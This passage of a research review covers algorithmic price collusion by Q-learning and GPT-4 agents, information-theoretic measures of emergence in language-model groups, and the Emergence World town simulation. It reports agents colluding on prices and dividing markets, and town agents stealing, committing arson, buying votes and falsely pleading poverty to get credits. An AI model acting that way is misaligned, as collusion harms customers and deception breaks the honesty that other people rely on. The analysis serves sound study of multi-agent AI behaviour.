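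Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each program with a handwritten opponent that did punish undercutting. It charged a high price until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs had triggered this punishment. Table size was not the obstacle, since handwritten punishment rules fit in the same table.

The two teams disagree most about whether a program could earn more by changing its strategy. Calvano and colleagues calculated that their programs fell short of the best response by only 0.2 per cent on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best response would raise profit by 17.5 per cent, or by 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. They attribute the difference to the earlier calculation, which, as they read it, allowed one change of price followed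 by a return to the old strategy, whereas theirs allowed any sequence of prices. Applying both calculations to the same tables would show whether this explains the difference.

In later work, Calvano and colleagues distinguished "genuine" collusion from "spurious" high prices, such as those that arise when every entry starts too high, as in Asker and colleagues' first market. They classed their 2020 programs as genuine. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that label when it comes to the one-round price cut, which is unprofitable, but not for the longer plans that would be profitable. They argue that prices stay high mainly because neither program ever tries those plans.

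Theorists have since found other ways that programs can arrive at high prices without punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can get locked into high prices forever, with a probability above a known minimum. The simpler programs in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) estimate demand from past sales using a faulty model, then charge whatever price looks best. This too can systematically produce high prices, even if the programs are not exactly synchronised.

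### From the simulation to real markets

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take several years even if each round lasted only a few minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but what the program learns there depends heavily on its partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, because the programs were still learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept learning off. Their programs' score, on a similar scale based on prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 with their original partners to 0.13 with new ones.

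This makes it harder in practice for firms to collude through software, which gives competition authorities some reassurance. In the published version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues add that rival firms must all use the same kind of program, with the same settings and prices, and start at the same moment. They think this much coordination suggests an explicit agreement. They also found that Q-learning earned less than the first alternative pricing rule they tried, so a firm would have little reason to choose it.

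*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* also reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning in particular. But pricing software of some kind does seem to raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that compete in local pairs. Their margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the interaction between the programs matters, though it does not show how they work or whether they make threats.

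### Language models that set prices

The text used to train a language model already covers prices, competitors and price wars, so the model does not need hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Rewording the prompt in small, seemingly harmless ways changed prices substantially.

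A firm could therefore raise its prices by accident when someone rewrites an instruction. Engineers can vary the learning speed of a Q-learning program step by step and map the results, as Calvano and colleagues did, but they have no comparable way to test every phrase that might matter. Hoshino and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to wording in the newer GPT-5.2 when they tested matching mechanisms.

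Firms can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models decided how much of several products to sell. The agents remembered earlier rounds but could not message one another. They still divided the products between them, so that each firm specialised. *Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso (2026) on markets where language models do the shopping. In those markets, online platforms and the sellers on them separately learned strategies that exploited the shopping agents' biases, and consumers were worse off.

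In many of these experiments, every firm uses the same kind of program, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* puts different language models into a market with Calvano and colleagues' demand formula. Testing mixed markets is important because den Boer and colleagues' main reassurance was that rivals would have to use matching software for high prices to emerge. That reassurance is weaker for language models in any case, since competing firms may well buy the same popular model without consulting each other.

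GPT-4 is several generations old, so the prices its agents chose are a poor guide to what current models would charge. Willis and colleagues found large differences between language models in other social dilemmas, which is a reason to repeat the pricing tests with each new model. Researchers could also adapt Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's test with strangers by putting agents from separate runs, with their memories intact, in the same market. Q-learning programs failed to keep prices high in that test, but language models might succeed because they learned about pricing from a shared body of human text and not only from one partner.

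### Whose goal the price serves

A high price serves the owners of both programs. It harms customers, who pay more or go without, and defeats the purpose of the competition authority. The result was informative for Calvano and colleagues, who wanted to know whether programs could learn to collude.

The high price does not serve the owners perfectly. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's figures, most programs could earn more by exploiting their partner. Each program falls somewhat short of its own objective, but the two firms together earn more than they would by competing. This is the reverse of the failures in Altmann and colleagues' grid worlds.

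Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, offer a way to describe such conflicts. They measure misalignment for a particular set of agents, who may be people, organisations or programs, and a particular "problem area". For every pair of agents, c is the probability that their goals conflict, from 0 to 1, and w₁ and w₂ show how much each of them cares about the area, also from 0 to 1. The misalignment is the average over all pairs of

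c × √(w₁ × w₂)

Kierans and colleagues apply this measure to a shop, its customer and the program that recommends products. For groceries, where their goals mostly match, misalignment is 0.09. For household goods it is 0.42, because the program encourages impulse purchases that the customer wants to avoid. The average is 0.26, which hides most of the difference.

The same formula works for a pricing program, but whether the program is aligned depends on which agents and problem area are considered. Suppose a firm's owner and its program want a high price, a customer and the competition authority want a low one, and all four care about the price as much as possible. Four of the six pairs of agents conflict completely, so misalignment is 4/6, or 0.67. For the owner and the program alone, it is 0. If the problem area is the product's safety instead of its price, all four may agree, and misalignment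 is 0 again.

The score does not measure harm, however. Suppose the group has one owner, one program and 98 customers. Only 196 of the 4,950 pairs now conflict, so misalignment falls to 0.04, although far more people are paying too much. The score is low because most pairs are two customers who agree with each other. It falls further if each customer loses only a few pence and hardly cares, even when the total loss is large. A competition authority would need to measure the customers' losses separately.

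According to *Learning to Charge More*, US law generally allows firms to charge high prices if they have not communicated, and the cases that have reached the courts involved agreements between people. In one case, sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. There is no such agreement when programs arrive at high prices independently.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. A test for punishment alone would miss the high prices in *Learning to Charge More* and in Asker and colleagues' first market. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy or learning method produces them. An authority that accepts this would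 compare the program's prices with the competitive level. It would also have to test the program against several rival programs, since one that prices competitively against an unfamiliar rival may not do so against the rival it has been learning alongside.

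## A number-guessing game: measuring emergence and comparing it with success

The studies of pricing programs measured results such as prices and profits. Some researchers instead measure emergence itself, by how much an outcome depends on several parts together rather than on each part alone. Unlike Bedau's criterion and the surprise test, this approach gives a number. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured emergence in groups of language-model agents playing a guessing game. The game has a clear goal, so his results also bear on whether groups with more emergence succeed more often.

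### Information in bits

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A truthful report of the toss carries 1 bit of information about it, and a report made at random carries none. In symbols,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y beforehand and H(Y given X) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning X. Mutual information is zero if X has nothing to do with Y. As Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, point out, it is also zero if Y is certain in advance, because there is then no uncertainty to reduce.

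With two sources of information about the same outcome, one can also ask how the information is spread between them. Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a method for this in 2010, called partial information decomposition. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend it as a common standard for AI research. It divides the information that X₁ and X₂ carry about Y into four amounts:

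- **Unique to X₁:** available from X₁ but not from X₂.
- **Unique to X₂:** available from X₂ but not from X₁.
- **Redundant:** available from either one alone.
- **Synergistic:** available only from both together.

Three equations connect these amounts to quantities that researchers can calculate from data:

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

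Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so researchers need one more rule. A common choice is the minimum rule, which sets the redundant information to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

### Two coins and a lamp

Two fair coin tosses each give a bit, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Program A turns a lamp on if the two bits differ, an operation called exclusive-or. Program B turns it on if they match.

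| First bit | Second bit | Lamp under A | Lamp under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off | On |
| 0 | 1 | On | Off |
| 1 | 0 | On | Off |
| 1 | 1 | Off | On |

Under program A, the lamp is on half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Given only the first bit, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, so that bit carries 0 bits of information about the lamp. The same is true of the second. Together they determine the lamp, so they carry 1 bit. By the minimum rule, the redundant information is 0, so both unique amounts are 0 and the whole bit is synergistic.

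The same calculation gives program B a synergy of 1 bit too. But for a designer who wants the lamp on when the bits differ, program B gives the wrong result every time, while A is always right.

Measuring synergy about the designer's success, instead of about the lamp, does not help. The designer always succeeds with program A and never with program B. Because the outcome is constant for each program, nothing can carry information about it, and the synergy is 0 for both.

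Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. The lamp is relevant to the task under both programs, so both meet this condition. The definition does not require a system to do the task well.

### Three tests for systems that change

In a simulation, the outcome of interest is usually a later state of the system. Riedl and Rosas describe three tests for this case. Two use a macro variable, V, a number or label that describes the whole system, such as the position of a flock's centre.

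1. **Emergence capacity.** For each pair of parts, the researcher calculates how much synergistic information their present states carry about their joint next state, and takes the median over all pairs. This requires no macro variable, but it misses synergy that appears only among three or more parts.
2. **Unique information.** The researcher checks whether V carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous test, but it requires detailed statistics on all the parts at once.
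3. **The practical criterion.** The researcher calculates the score

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(part 1 now; V later) + … + I(part n now; V later)]

The first term measures how well the whole predicts its own future. Each term in the brackets measures how well one part alone predicts that future. A positive score means that the whole predicts itself better than the separate contributions of its parts would suggest.

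The practical criterion comes from *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), which also describes a very pure case. A row of random bits changes at every step, but whether the number of ones is odd or even tends to stay the same. If it never changes, its current value perfectly predicts its next value, which gives 1 bit of information. No single bit in the row helps predict it, so Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1.

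The score has a known bias against parts that behave alike. Suppose ten identical parts switch between two states in step, and V is their average. V predicts its own next value perfectly, which counts as 1 bit, but each part also predicts V's next value perfectly. The formula subtracts that same bit once for each part, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. A negative score is therefore inconclusive. Short records cause the opposite bias, because chance patterns in them look like information. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing the score with scores from shuffled data.

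### Gliders, flocks and untouched coins

Rosas and colleagues tried the practical criterion on two models. In the Game of Life, they placed two patterns opposite each other on a 15-by-15 board and ran it for 1,000 moves. V recorded which kinds of pattern were present. The score was 0.58, so the patterns met the criterion. They also simulated flocks of ten boids, with the flock's centre as V, and varied how strongly the boids avoided one another. The score was clearly positive at intermediate strengths, where flocks form and break up.

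With no avoidance, the boids circled tightly around a slowly moving centre and the score was negative. Rosas and colleagues suspected that the boids' similar movements had caused this. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, tested the idea by adding back what the formula subtracts too often. Their first correction adds n − 1 times the information that all n parts share. For the ten identical parts, this adds 9 and brings the score from −9 to 0. For the boids, it had this effect:

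| Avoidance | Average score | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Intermediate | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| High | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |

When Sas and colleagues applied every correction, the tightly circling flock scored highest of the three. They want more settings tested before anyone draws a firm conclusion. Still, an animator who needed a flock to cross the screen would have little use for boids that circle on the spot. The first correction also raised the average score for schools of ten real fish from −0.01 to 0.98, so the uncorrected score had missed visible coordination.

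The score can also be positive, and so pass the test for emergence, when nothing interacts. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and then left on a table, and V is the number of heads. V is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so it has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Because the coins stay as they are, V predicts its later value perfectly, and the first term is 1.5. Looking at one coin leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about V, so each coin gives 0.5 bits of information about it. Ψ is therefore 1.5 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

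Liardi and colleagues proved something similar for a large number of randomly moving particles, with their average position as V. The particles passed the test even with no forces between them, and joining them with springs lowered the score. Liardi and colleagues therefore advise against treating the size of the score as an amount of emergence. They suggest that a positive score may only mean that V is "statistically autonomous", meaning that V predicts itself without help from the details. Emergent behaviour in the usual sense also requires the parts to interact, which a researcher has to establish separately.

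### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's game, which Robert Goldstone and colleagues had designed for people, each agent in a group names a whole number from 0 to 50. The group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents cannot communicate, and they don't know the size of the group or each other's guesses.

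Riedl's prompts told every agent to use binary search, which means always guessing the middle of the range that is still possible. This is efficient for a single player but can trap a group. Suppose ten agents follow the instruction in exactly the same way and the target is 87:

| Round | Each agent's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | Too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | Too high |
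| 3 | 6 | 60 | Too low |
| 4 | 9 | 90 | Too high |
| 5 | 7 | 70 | Too low |
| 6 | 8 | 80 | Too low |

Now 8 is too low and 9 is too high. Ten identical whole-number guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so this group can never reach 87. It would win if seven agents guessed 9 and three guessed 8. As in Altmann and colleagues' grid worlds, every agent can follow its own instructions while the group fails.

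Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts:

- **Plain.** The prompt contained only the rules, the record of earlier rounds and the advice about binary search.
- **Persona.** Each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Persona and others.** Each agent received a character and an instruction to think, as a secondary approach, about what the others might guess and to complement them.

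He used the group's error (its total minus the target) as the macro variable. He sorted each agent's guesses into a lower and an upper half before calculating information, because a game has too few rounds for a finer division.

He compared the scores with those from shuffled versions of the same games. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the group's total but breaks up any consistent roles. Another moved blocks of rounds around, which breaks the link between one round and the next. He also simulated agents that mechanically follow binary search, to see how much apparent coordination the feedback alone would produce.

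### More coordination, but no more wins

When Riedl pooled the results, the groups passed the practical criterion under all three prompts. The evidence for any single group was weak. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed individually at the 5 per cent level, which is less than the 5 per cent or so that chance should produce, so the finding depends on many small differences in the same direction.

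His other measures separated the prompts more clearly:

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that individually passed the emergence-capacity test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information that three agents together carry about the next group error | About zero | About zero | Clearly above zero |
| Groups whose agents differed consistently | Fewest | More | Most |
| Success rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

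Agents that thought about the others behaved most like a coordinated team. They settled into different roles, and their guesses carried information about the group's next error. But fewer of their groups passed the emergence-capacity test, and they did not win significantly more often. The prompt also asked them to complement one another, which makes some of their coordination less surprising.

Coordination can increase without more wins because errors can be predictable without being small. If the target is 87 and ten agents all alternate between guessing 8 and 9, their total alternates between 80 and 90. The group never wins, because its error is always −7 or +3, but the guesses of any three agents are enough to predict whether the next total will be too high or too low.

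Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt:

| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: persona and others | Groups with consistent differences between agents, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89% |

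Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, usually lost. Its groups swung between guessing too high and too low. Yet the pooled emergence-capacity test was highly significant for these groups, and in most of them the agents differed consistently from one another. With the other three models, groups did better when the agents had characters. Adding the instruction to think about others then lowered the success rate for Gemini and Qwen3.

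Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, had particular trouble settling on a guess. It would note that 8 was too low and 9 too high, then reread the instructions and repeat the same reasoning without ever giving a guess. Its reasoning often mentioned that the other agents might have changed their guesses, but didn't settle on a response. Riedl got it to play more reliably by adding one line to the prompt, which told agents to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering more than once.

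### Synergy and redundancy together

Riedl then asked whether synergy or redundancy predicted which GPT-4.1 groups would win. Winning groups stop playing while losing groups go on and have more time to develop synergy, so he measured both over the first ten rounds only. About 23 per cent of groups had finished by then, so he gave extra weight to similar groups that were still playing. He also allowed for the prompt and how hard each target was.

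Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), meaning that the effect of each depended on the level of the other. Each extra unit of redundancy multiplied the effect of a unit of synergy on the odds of winning by e^0.24, or about 1.27. If neither had any effect of its own, and a group with zero on both had an even chance of winning, a group with one unit of each would have a chance of about 56 per cent.

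This makes sense in the game, because the agents need common ground to get close to the target. With a target of 87, they should all guess around 8 or 9, and without that common ground their total may land anywhere. They also need to differ in the right way, with seven choosing 9 and three choosing 8, because if they all choose the same number the total is stuck at 80 or 90. Riedl notes that research on human teams has found a similar need for both shared aims and complementary contributions.

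The evidence is moderate. A p-value of 0.014 means that a result at least this strong would occur about once in 70 experiments if there were no interaction, but Riedl ran many tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. He assigned the prompts at random but could not assign synergy, so something else may have raised both synergy and success. He also tested whether the instruction to think about others improved performance by increasing synergy. The estimated effect was small and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). All the evidence comes from one game, which suits the theory especially well because winning usually requires agents to differ.

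### Choices that change the result

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to use, how far ahead to look or how to calculate redundancy. Each choice can change the result.

Suppose a lamp is on only if two fair bits are both 1. Together, the bits carry 0.81 bits of information about the lamp, and each alone carries 0.31. The minimum rule counts 0.31 bits as redundant, which leaves 0.50 for synergy. Riedl and Rosas also describe a rule that counts as synergy only what one could reveal about the lamp without giving away either bit, which gives 0.31. Researchers have proposed many such rules, but none can have every property they want because some of those properties contradict one another. The rules often agree in practice.

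The minimum rule also produces false synergy for the two untouched coins. Together they carry 2 bits about their joint later state, and each carries 1. The rule counts 1 bit as redundant, although the coins have nothing in common, and this leaves 1 bit of synergy. Two independent parts that stay as they are can therefore score well on emergence capacity. A shuffle that breaks only the timing between parts, and preserves each part's own pattern over time, would show that this synergy is false.

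Riedl's results changed when he sorted guesses into three bins instead of two. After he removed straight-line trends from the guesses, the plain and persona groups passed the emergence-capacity test, while the groups that thought about others failed it (p = 0.991). When he instead subtracted the behaviour of his mechanical binary searchers, only the groups that thought about others passed (p = 0.025). He considers the second comparison stricter and attributes the first result to sparse data. Both analyses are reasonable, but they rank the prompts in opposite orders.

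The choice of macro variable matters too. The group's error is a natural choice in a game with a target, but a flock or a simulated city has no equally obvious one. Trying many variables until one passes the test shows little. A variable chosen because it relates to the goal is more informative, though the builder must then know the goal.

Finally, the full decomposition quickly becomes unmanageable. Two sources give 4 amounts of information, three give 18, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. Riedl therefore looked at pairs and triplets of agents. A group of ten contains only 45 pairs and 120 triplets, but this approach can miss larger patterns. For example, if a lamp lights only when an odd number of four bits are ones, no pair or triplet of those bits carries any information about the lamp.

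### Effective information

Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence compares descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail. His measure, effective information, is the mutual information between a system's present and next states when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely.

A system has four states, A, B, C and D. It moves at random among A, B and C if it starts in one of them, and it stays at D if it starts there. If the experimenter sets the state at random, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty for A, B and C, and none for D. The effective information is therefore 2 − 0.75 × 1.58 = 0.81 bits. If we treat A, B and C as one state called "not D", the system has two states, each always followed by itself, and the effective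 information is 1 bit. The coarser description has the stronger link between cause and effect, and Hoel counts this as causal emergence.

This approach suits simulations better than nature, because a builder can put a simulation into any state. But even a small Life board has far too many states to try them all. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) points out that Hoel's theories require someone to choose the coarser description in advance. It derives exact solutions for one class of systems, partly to make that choice easier to automate. Rosas and colleagues object that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in practice. Like synergy, effective information doesn't take the designer's goals into account. In the example, it is 1 bit whether the designer wants state D or fears it.

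### Abilities that appear with size

Language model researchers often use "emergence" in another sense, which compares models of different sizes and does not require several agents. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when performance rose sharply.

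In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has ten digits, and a model is equally likely to get each one right, steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden leap:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
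|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct sums, the improvement with model size became gradual and predictable. Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide progress. But they thought this didn't fully explain the sudden jumps in performance, because they also found jumps on multiple-choice tasks.

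*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a later review from November 2026, concludes that scoring explains only some of the reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty, however the task is scored. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists under different scores and prompts, and looking for a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

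Riedl and Rosas argue that synergy avoids this dispute because it does not depend on how anyone scores performance. It does depend on the other choices they list, as the analysis with three groups of guesses showed. Success in the guessing game is also all-or-nothing, so a group that misses the target by 1 fails just like a group that misses by 100. The instruction to think about others may have brought groups closer to the target without producing more exact hits. The average distance from the target would show such an improvement, and comparing that distance with synergy and redundancy would better test whether either one helps a group towards its goal.

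## Emergence World: five towns that differed only in their language models

Emergence AI, a start-up that sells agent systems to businesses, built a simulated town for language-model agents. They could trade, write, pass laws, steal and set fire to buildings, whereas the agents in Riedl's guessing game could only name numbers. In spring 2026 the company ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four copies each used a single language model, and the fifth used a mixture. In one town every agent survived and committed no recorded crimes, while in another every agent died within about four days.

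*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) presents the five towns as evidence that safety depends on the whole group of agents and its surroundings, as well as on each model. How far the evidence supports this depends on what the towns allowed, rewarded and forbade.

### The town and its rules

The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Its clock and weather follow New York's, and agents can read real news and search the internet. Each agent keeps a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. All five towns began with the same ten residents:

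| Agent | Role | Part of its instructions | Model in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | Scientist | Run social experiments and publish the results | Grok |
| Horizon | Explorer | Visit places and test what is possible there | GPT-5-mini |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Take risks that other agents avoid | Claude |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Test and influence how others behave | Gemini |
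| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Turn information into leverage | Grok |
| Spark | Innovation leader | Recruit others into new projects | GPT-5-mini |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | "Manufacture productive conflict" | Gemini |
| Anvil | Engineer | Find out what the town lacks and design it | Grok |
| Flora | Resource strategist | "Build loyalty or destabilize rivals" | Gemini |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Create traditions and preserve shared history | Claude |

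The program scores each agent from 0 to 100 on four needs: energy, knowledge, self-care and influence. Energy falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches 0 dies. To recharge, an agent must go home and spend credits. It starts with 3 credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements at regular meetings, where the other agents vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask other agents for credits, or steal them.

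Agents act only through tools, of which there are more than 120. Most are for ordinary activities such as walking, talking, writing blog posts and running code, and many work only in certain places. Three let agents commit crimes by punching another agent, stealing all of a nearby agent's credits (up to 10), or setting a building on fire, which forces everyone out for four hours. Akkil and colleagues included these three tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas".

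According to the paper, the town's constitution, the prompt and the tool descriptions gave the agents explicit rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. But none of the texts it reproduces forbids lying or hoarding. The constitution's five original articles cover amendments, civic participation, contribution, identity and credits, and they ban none of these acts. The prompt calls violence criminal and theft illegal, and the tool descriptions label theft, violence and arson as crimes.

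Some of the wording also invites the acts it forbids. The prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore influence, then adds that violence is criminal. The description of arson tells an agent to use it only if "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which an angry character could read as permission.

Any agent at the town hall can propose a law. A proposal passes when 70 per cent of all agents support it. The proposer's support counts automatically, so a proposal in a full town needs six more votes. Agents can use proposals to amend the constitution, add a tool, create a new resident or delete an existing one. A separate language-model agent, the Town Hall Administrator, carries out the decisions.

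The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. Each agent's prompt included the name of its model, so the towns differed in that line of text as well as in the models.

### A scorecard with eleven indicators

Akkil and colleagues assessed each town on eleven indicators rather than a single score, and nine of them appear here. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's web page, *Emergence World*, and the other figures come from the paper.

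| Indicator | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Punches, thefts and arsons | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 352 |
| Votes in favour of proposals | 98% | 55–85% | Accounts differ | No votes | About 55% |
| Places that at least three agents visited | 88% | 94% | 65% | 24% | 100% |
| Lawful tools that at least three agents used | 73% | 77% | 56% | 21% | 82% |
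| Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Verified deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| New tools that agents made | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The other two indicators describe the agents' relationships and their economy.

Total crime counts make towns that died early look less criminal than they were. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days and the Gemini agents committed 683 in 15 days, but both rates are about 46 a day. Crime cannot fully explain the Grok town's extinction, though the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) puts the two side by side as if it did. The Gemini agents committed crimes at the same rate, and all ten survived. Injuries and thefts may have hastened the Grok town's end, but an agent dies only when it runs out of energy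 or the others vote to delete it. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, and all died within seven days because they did not do what they needed to survive.

Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, nearly all in favour, despite the prompt's instruction not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues place this in their "rubber-stamp" range, but the voting rule may have exaggerated the agreement. A proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined the proposer, and the town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so opponents who reached the town hall late may have missed the chance to vote.

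The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable.

Akkil and colleagues also labelled each town, but not all of the labels match their written criteria. They labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", a category that requires the population to be intact, although all ten agents had died. They define "collapse" as fewer than half of the original agents still operating before the end, so the Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed towns all collapsed.

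### Lies in the town without crime

Agents can lie without a special tool, so the researchers had to look for deception in what the agents said and wrote. Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns and flagged possible deceptions, and the researchers checked each flag against the records of credits, votes and events. Many flags were wrong. In the mixed town, only 12 of 28 passed this check, partly because Gemini had flagged true accusations of theft and arson as lies.

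The 18 verified deceptions in the Claude town were almost all false claims of poverty. An agent would say that it had no credits and would soon shut down, and ask others to send it one, while its account still held credits. Another 11 flags came from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see whether anyone would check them. Akkil and colleagues counted these separately because it is debatable whether an announced experiment is a violation.

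The Claude town had the most verified deceptions of the five, 18, but this does not show that Claude agents lied more readily. The same plea sent to five agents counts as five deceptions, and the town's 29 flags come from about six episodes. The town also lasted longer than some others. Its agents averaged 1.2 verified deceptions a day over 15 days, compared with about 1 a day over four days for the Grok agents.

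All these counts may be too low. The flagging model received at most 300 characters of detail about each action, so it would have missed subtler deceptions, such as leaving out an important fact.

Begging was attractive because credits kept an agent alive, a request cost almost nothing, and the program did not punish false requests. The agents were much less successful at corruption. In the Grok town they offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times, but the records from all five towns confirm only two bought votes and no completed bribe. One of the two was an exchange of votes without payment, and in the other the recipient returned the credits.

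### Agents in mixed company

The main evidence for the claim that safety depends on the group comes from the mixed town. For each model, Akkil and colleagues compared the share of its agents' actions that broke the rules in the town where every agent ran on that model with the share in the mixed town.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
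| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

They call the change "normative drift", meaning that agents move towards the norms of those around them.

For Claude, the rise consists of three acts by one agent, Kade, in a quarrel with Flora, an agent that ran on Gemini. Flora had been setting fire to buildings since the fourth day, and by the tenth it had burned Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade did nothing else of the kind in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, broke no rules.

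This looks more like retaliation than a gradual change of norms. Nobody in the Claude town burned anyone's home, so we can't tell from the zero there how a Claude agent responds to arson. Kade may have had the same disposition in both towns but a reason to act on it in only one.

The violation rate fell much more among the Grok agents. At the Grok town's rate, their 2,277 actions in the mixed town would have included about 105 violations, but they committed 10. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding majority restrained them. However, the Grok town's rate is an average over all ten roles, while the Grok agents in the mixed town had only three: scientist, engineer and intelligence specialist. Gemini agents had the roles with instructions to manufacture conflict and destabilise rivals. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

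The Grok agents may also have met fewer opponents who hit back when they lived among other models. In their own town, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day and Anchor immediately punched back. Within 90 minutes, the agents were making threats and stealing. If conflicts escalate this way only when both agents respond in kind, spreading Grok agents among other models would stop many of those conflicts from escalating. The other agents in a town would then affect an agent's conduct without anyone adopting a norm.

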